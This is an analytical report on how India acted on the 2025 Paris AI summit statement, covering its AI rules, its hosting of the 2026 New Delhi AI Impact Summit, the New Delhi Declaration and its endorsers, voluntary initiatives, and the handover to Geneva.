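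Modi's request for a more inclusive Global Partnership on AI was not part of the statement. The partnership now works jointly with the OECD, under arrangements that members approved in New Delhi in 2024, before the Paris summit. Its council of ministers and other senior figures met there again in February 2026, alongside India's summit, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Meeting in India gave the country visibility but did not change who does the partnership's research. The three national centres that support its experts are in France, Canada and Japan, all rich countries. India's effort to make the partnership more inclusive remains partial unless the membership or the centres change.

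### Safety, information integrity and transparency

The signatories also promised further work on information integrity and transparency. India has since acted on both, but by very different means.

India's firmest step came in February 2026, when MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to deal with deepfakes and other synthetic media. Platforms must now ensure that such content is clearly labelled, and the largest must ask users to declare it and then check their declarations. The ministry also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful material after an official order from 36 hours to three. Companies that ignore these duties risk losing their legal protection from liability for what users post. The three-hour limit leaves platforms little time to question a mistaken or abusive order. Still, the amended rules count as action on the statement because they are binding law on the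 one risk that the signatories singled out.

India mostly leaves AI transparency to companies' goodwill. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness and systems that people can understand. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. Developers must still obey existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and online content. The guidelines also encourage companies to publish transparency reports, handle complaints and report incidents to a proposed national database. They do not require companies to obtain a licence or test a model before releasing it.

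The guidelines also propose a governance group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise it. These bodies could eventually produce firmer duties, but the guidelines do not currently require companies to publish transparency reports. Kirti Vardhan Singh nevertheless cited the guidelines in Geneva as reflecting India's philosophy of "AI for all". By the same test as before, they are partial action on transparency, because the government has set out what it wants but lets companies decide whether to do it.

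The IndiaAI Safety Institute also has no powers of compulsion. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, announced it on 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the statement. It is a network of universities and other research bodies around a small centre, and its tasks include research on bias, deepfake detection and ways to test models. It can develop a test, but it cannot make developers use it or keep a dangerous model off the market. This fits the "techno-legal" approach that Indian participants had defended at the Bengaluru roundtable. However, such tools give no protection against the riskiest systems if the developers of those systems choose not to use them.

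### The India-France declaration

India and France also made a bilateral declaration on AI on 12 February 2025, the day after the summit. In their joint statement, published on PMIndia, Modi and Macron called it a roadmap and spoke of a "philosophical convergence" on AI that is safe, open, secure and trustworthy. Its three practical items were open language models, a joint centre for digital sciences, and places for ten Indian start-ups at the incubator Station F.

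India made the most progress on the start-up plan. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission launched a programme with Station F and the business school HEC Paris to help ten Indian companies enter the European market. Neither government seems to have published figures on how much business the companies won there.

India's Department of Science and Technology and Inria signed a letter of intent for the centre, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. A letter of intent records a plan but provides no building, staff or budget, so without evidence that the centre has opened, this remains partial action.

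The two governments do not appear to have released any open language models they built together. The Bhashini device comes closest, and the French envoy Anne Bouverot cited Current AI's multilingual work in New Delhi as an example of cooperation between the countries. But an independent foundation and an Indian agency made the device by compressing existing models to fit, rather than by training an open model for French and Indian languages.

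### The IndiaAI Mission and the problem of attribution

Not everything India did after the Paris summit happened because of it, and the IndiaAI Mission is an example. The mission subsidises the use of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, which fits the signatories' first priority of wider access to AI. At the end of 2025, Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) advertised an investment of more than ₹10,300 crore (103 billion rupees, over $1 billion) and 38,000 GPUs. Comparing only these figures with the statement would give the misleading impression that India had made this investment to keep its promise.

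The IndiaAI Mission predates the Paris summit. Modi announced it in New Delhi at the 2023 summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, according to AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore. The government was still citing that figure in December 2025, so the Paris summit brought no visible increase in funding. In Paris, Modi described the mission as already under way, according to Embassy of India, Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

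The number of chips is slightly harder to judge, because it did grow. The cabinet had planned for at least 10,000 GPUs, but the government had lined up more than 18,000 by the end of January 2025, so the programme was well past its target before the summit. The summit may have encouraged officials to add the rest, but so may the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose low-cost and capable model had caused alarm in many capitals three weeks earlier. A new budget line after February 2025, or an official who gave the statement as a reason for buying more chips, would be evidence that the statement had influence, but timing alone is not.

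The signatories also wanted help for developing countries. Subsidised chips for a start-up in Bengaluru partly serve that aim, because India is a developing country and the chips narrow its gap with the United States. But they do not help a researcher in Kenya or Senegal unless India opens the programme to foreigners or shares what comes out of it, as Modi offered to do in Paris.

The Bhashini device is much more likely to be a result of the summit. Bhashini was already running, and its language models would have existed anyway, but Current AI began in Paris, and Abhishek Singh links the joint project to talks that followed Current AI's launch.

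## The summit India promised: New Delhi, February 2026

Modi said that "India would be happy to host the next Summit" in *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*. Macron's office confirmed the plan the same day, according to the Indian news site Odisha Bytes. The Paris statement does not mention an Indian summit.

Modi gave no date for the summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told reporters in Paris that India would host it "later this year". Hindustan Times' *India to host next AI summit later this year* (2025) gave the same timing after a briefing by Krishnan and Foreign Secretary Misri. India did host the summit, as Modi had promised, but later than his officials had said. It opened on 16 February 2026, about seven weeks after the end of 2025.

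India had changed the date by late spring. On 28 May 2025 the Government of India invited designs for the logo of an "AI Impact Summit 2026", and an early notice on the summit's website gave the dates as 19 and 20 February. Officials do not seem to have explained the choice. They probably needed the time, since they were still consulting on the themes in June and the French organisers had spent almost a year preparing for Paris. A drawback of the new date was that it fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

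### The programme and the guests

The government announced its framework that September, in Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025). It had three principles, called sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven themes, called chakras:

- human capital
- inclusion
- safe and trusted AI
- resilience
- science
- democratising AI resources
- social good

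India held a leaders' meeting and a large exhibition at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. At least 20 heads of state and government attended, including Macron and Brazil's President Lula, according to *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* also lists the UN secretary-general and the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees.

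The crowds were far larger than at any earlier summit. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) reports more than 500,000 "footfalls" over six days, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 participants. Footfalls are visits, so anyone who came every day was counted several times, and the number of people was probably well below either figure. Some attendees said the summit was open to many more people than its predecessors but drew fewer of the politicians and executives who make policy. China endorsed the declaration, although Time reported that the country was "all but absent" from the summit.

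Modi said more about safety than he had in Paris. In PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he proposed a trusted global framework for training data that would respect each country's data sovereignty. He also wanted AI platforms to make their safety rules visible and verifiable, a "glass box" instead of a black box. He said clear human values must guide AI, and cited the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it.

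The glass box is the most practical of these ideas, because an outsider could check whether a company had published its rules and was following them. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration adopted none of the three.

### Investment pledges

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the MeitY minister, said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments during the summit, according to NewsX. Nolan (2026), in *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit*, reported over $200 billion in investment. Both figures are sums of pledges, which companies can delay, reduce or abandon. They show that investors see India as a promising place to build data centres, but measuring how much India gained would require a tally of signed contracts and construction.

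The pledges look smaller beside American spending. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

### Disorder and criticism

Nolan described the event as badly run. Police closed roads to let important guests through, which left speakers and delegates stranded across the city. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had to address a meeting about the report by video link. Exhibitors said that staff cleared the hall around midday on the first day for a visit by Modi, and that the gates stayed shut until about six. One Indian founder found his display devices missing when the hall reopened, though he later said police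 had recovered them. Officials also told Galgotias University to leave after its staff apparently presented a Chinese-made robot dog as their own.

Vaishnaw apologised on the second day and said a "war room" was dealing with problems, NewsDrum reported. He blamed an "overwhelming" turnout, according to Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises for AI Summit Troubles*, while the opposition leader Mallikarjun Kharge accused the government of mismanagement. The turnout explains the queues but not why organisers emptied the exhibition for a prime minister's visit.

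Human rights groups had more serious complaints. In Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the summit's rhetoric with the harm AI systems do in India, where she said they power "a state-led agenda of authoritarian practices". The day before the opening, Gupta wrote in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) that the city's preparations had included forcibly evicting homeless people from a main road.

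Apar Gupta's organisation, the Internet Freedom Foundation, also analysed the programme and found that the talk of "democratisation" had not brought more space for privacy, non-discrimination and other rights, according to a Tech Policy Press article. Alanoca and Okolo reported complaints that companies had captured the summit and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. But India did bring a wider range of perspectives into the official programme, according to another Tech Policy Press article.

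In Paris, the Indian officials Misri and Krishnan had already said of AI regulation in general that existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, dealt with the issues. Those laws may well restrain companies and criminals, but Amnesty's complaint is about the state's own use of AI.

### The New Delhi Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has a preamble, a section on each of the seven themes and a conclusion. In most sections, the endorsers describe a benefit of AI and then "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary initiative. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

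Diplomats had finished the wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. In Paris, by contrast, the organisers had replaced a sentence on governance in the last few days.

News outlets reported different totals for the endorsers, mainly because governments kept joining. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which matches the 91 except that it omits the International Fund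 for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The foreign ministry's list has since grown to 92, with 90 countries and the two organisations.

The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Governments this divided could agree only on a text that committed them to little. Nigeria, one of the nine founders of the public interest AI platform in Paris, is not on the list.

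| Subject | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should be based on human rights | No mention |
| Safety | "Trust and Safety"; a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI; no specific danger |
| Market concentration | Innovation without a few firms dominating the market | No mention |
| Energy | Sustainable AI; support for an energy observatory | Energy-efficient AI; voluntary principles and a playbook |
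| National sovereignty | Countries own their transition strategies; open models follow national rules | Cooperation that respects national sovereignty and national laws |
| UN processes | A commitment to help start two UN bodies | No UN body named |
| Voluntary wording | Non-binding; notes companies' earlier voluntary commitments | Non-binding; "voluntary" appears ten times |

The endorsers kept India's main theme, that AI resources should be more affordable and accessible so that all countries can develop and use the technology. They also shared the Paris signatories' interest in skills and energy, and added sections on scientific research and on copying successful uses of AI from one country to another.

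Most of what the New Delhi Declaration dropped from the Paris text was language about rights and risk. The Paris signatories had wanted AI to be "human rights-based", "ethical" and "safe" (quoted in Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026). None of these words appears in the New Delhi Declaration. India also changed its own wording. The theme the government had called "Safe & Trusted AI" in September became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion" became "Access for Social Empowerment". It is not known who asked for these changes.

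The declaration left out the UN bodies, so it gave governments no new reason to support the UN's work, and India, as host, lost a chance to get more of them to do so. The omission did not cancel earlier promises.

### Why the United States and Britain endorsed it

Brookings called the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement and Donald Trump's administration had since withdrawn from several multilateral organisations. Observers have suggested softer wording, American commercial interests and Indian diplomacy as reasons for the endorsement, and the evidence is strongest for the wording.

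Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The Paris declaration had committed its signatories to helping start that UN dialogue, and had called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The New Delhi declaration avoided these subjects. It respected national sovereignty and stressed repeatedly that its terms were voluntary, so Washington could endorse it without changing its position.

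Kratsios also warned countries against international efforts that are "purely symbolic". A sceptic could describe the New Delhi Declaration that way, though a symbolic text was also easy to endorse. Kratsios did accept national regulation, saying that policy frameworks to protect the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust.

The United States had a commercial reason to support the declaration. Its delegation included an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Kratsios spoke at a session on American AI exports, ThePrint reported. He presented the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries buy American chips, models and data centres. He also announced new financing for developing countries, a scheme to connect their companies with American suppliers, and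 a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of technical volunteers. India had gathered these potential customers in New Delhi, so refusing its declaration would have been awkward.

Yet Vance had also promoted American AI in Paris, and the United States still refused to sign the declaration. The export programme gave Washington more to gain from signing in New Delhi, but it probably would have refused again if the declaration had kept the Paris wording.

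Indian diplomacy is harder to assess. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the endorsements a "diplomatic victory" for India. German Marshall Fund's *Going Big on Applied AI* noted progress towards an interim trade framework with the United States after a year of strained relations. Better relations may have helped, but India probably contributed most as host, by steering governments towards a text that almost anyone could accept. If so, Indian diplomacy worked through the softer wording, and India gained its long list of endorsers by giving up much of what it had signed in Paris.

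Britain's decision to endorse the New Delhi Declaration is more puzzling, because both of the objections it raised in Paris apply at least as strongly to the new text. The declaration is even vaguer on governance than the Paris statement, and its short section on secure AI does not mention national security.

The British government does not seem to have explained the change. Before the summit, the UK government (2026) said its delegation, led by Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy, would promote AI as a source of growth, jobs and better public services, which fits the declaration well. techUK (2026), a trade body, described a wider move across the summits "from safety to competitive advantage". But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, refusing to sign in Paris and endorsing the declaration in New Delhi. Two decisions are too few to prove that Britain was following the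 United States, but they make its denial in Paris less convincing.

### The initiatives and the companies' commitments

The endorsers attached at least one voluntary initiative to each theme:

- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI encourages wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation.
- The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for sharing successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy and expand them.
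- The Trusted AI Commons collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note.
- The International Network of AI for Science Institutions links research bodies so that they can pool their AI capabilities.
- A platform on social empowerment lets participants exchange what they have learned about widening access.
- A set of principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development advise governments on preparing workers.
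- The principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure, encourage systems that use less energy.

Most of these call for participants to share something or consult a document. None requires a government to pay for computing power, which Modi had said the Global South lacked. The Trusted AI Commons could be useful to a regulator with few engineers if someone keeps the tools up to date.

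Separately, AI companies made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is about sharing anonymised data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. The other is about testing models better across languages and cultures, which suits India especially well because a model that works safely in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil.

These commitments are much narrower than the ones companies made at Seoul in 2024, when they agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks". Time reported that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts at coordination. Usage data and language tests can reveal problems that ordinary users meet, but a government could not use them to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

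### The handover to Geneva

The Swiss ambassador to India recalled in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) that Modi had handed the series over to Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin. Switzerland will hold the next summit with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and other UN partners. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

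The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced those dates at the UN dialogue in July 2026. He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty governments. He said AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. The coalition's position does not commit the Geneva summit to anything, but it suggests the hosts may want to bring back subjects that the New Delhi endorsers left out. Rösti said Switzerland would also press for developing countries to take part in AI, which would continue India's main theme.

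In August the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. It expects to spend nearly six million francs and says sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). That rule should please critics who thought companies had too much power in New Delhi. Gerhard Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, called in November for more than a friendly group photo. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) argued that the summit must produce results because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.
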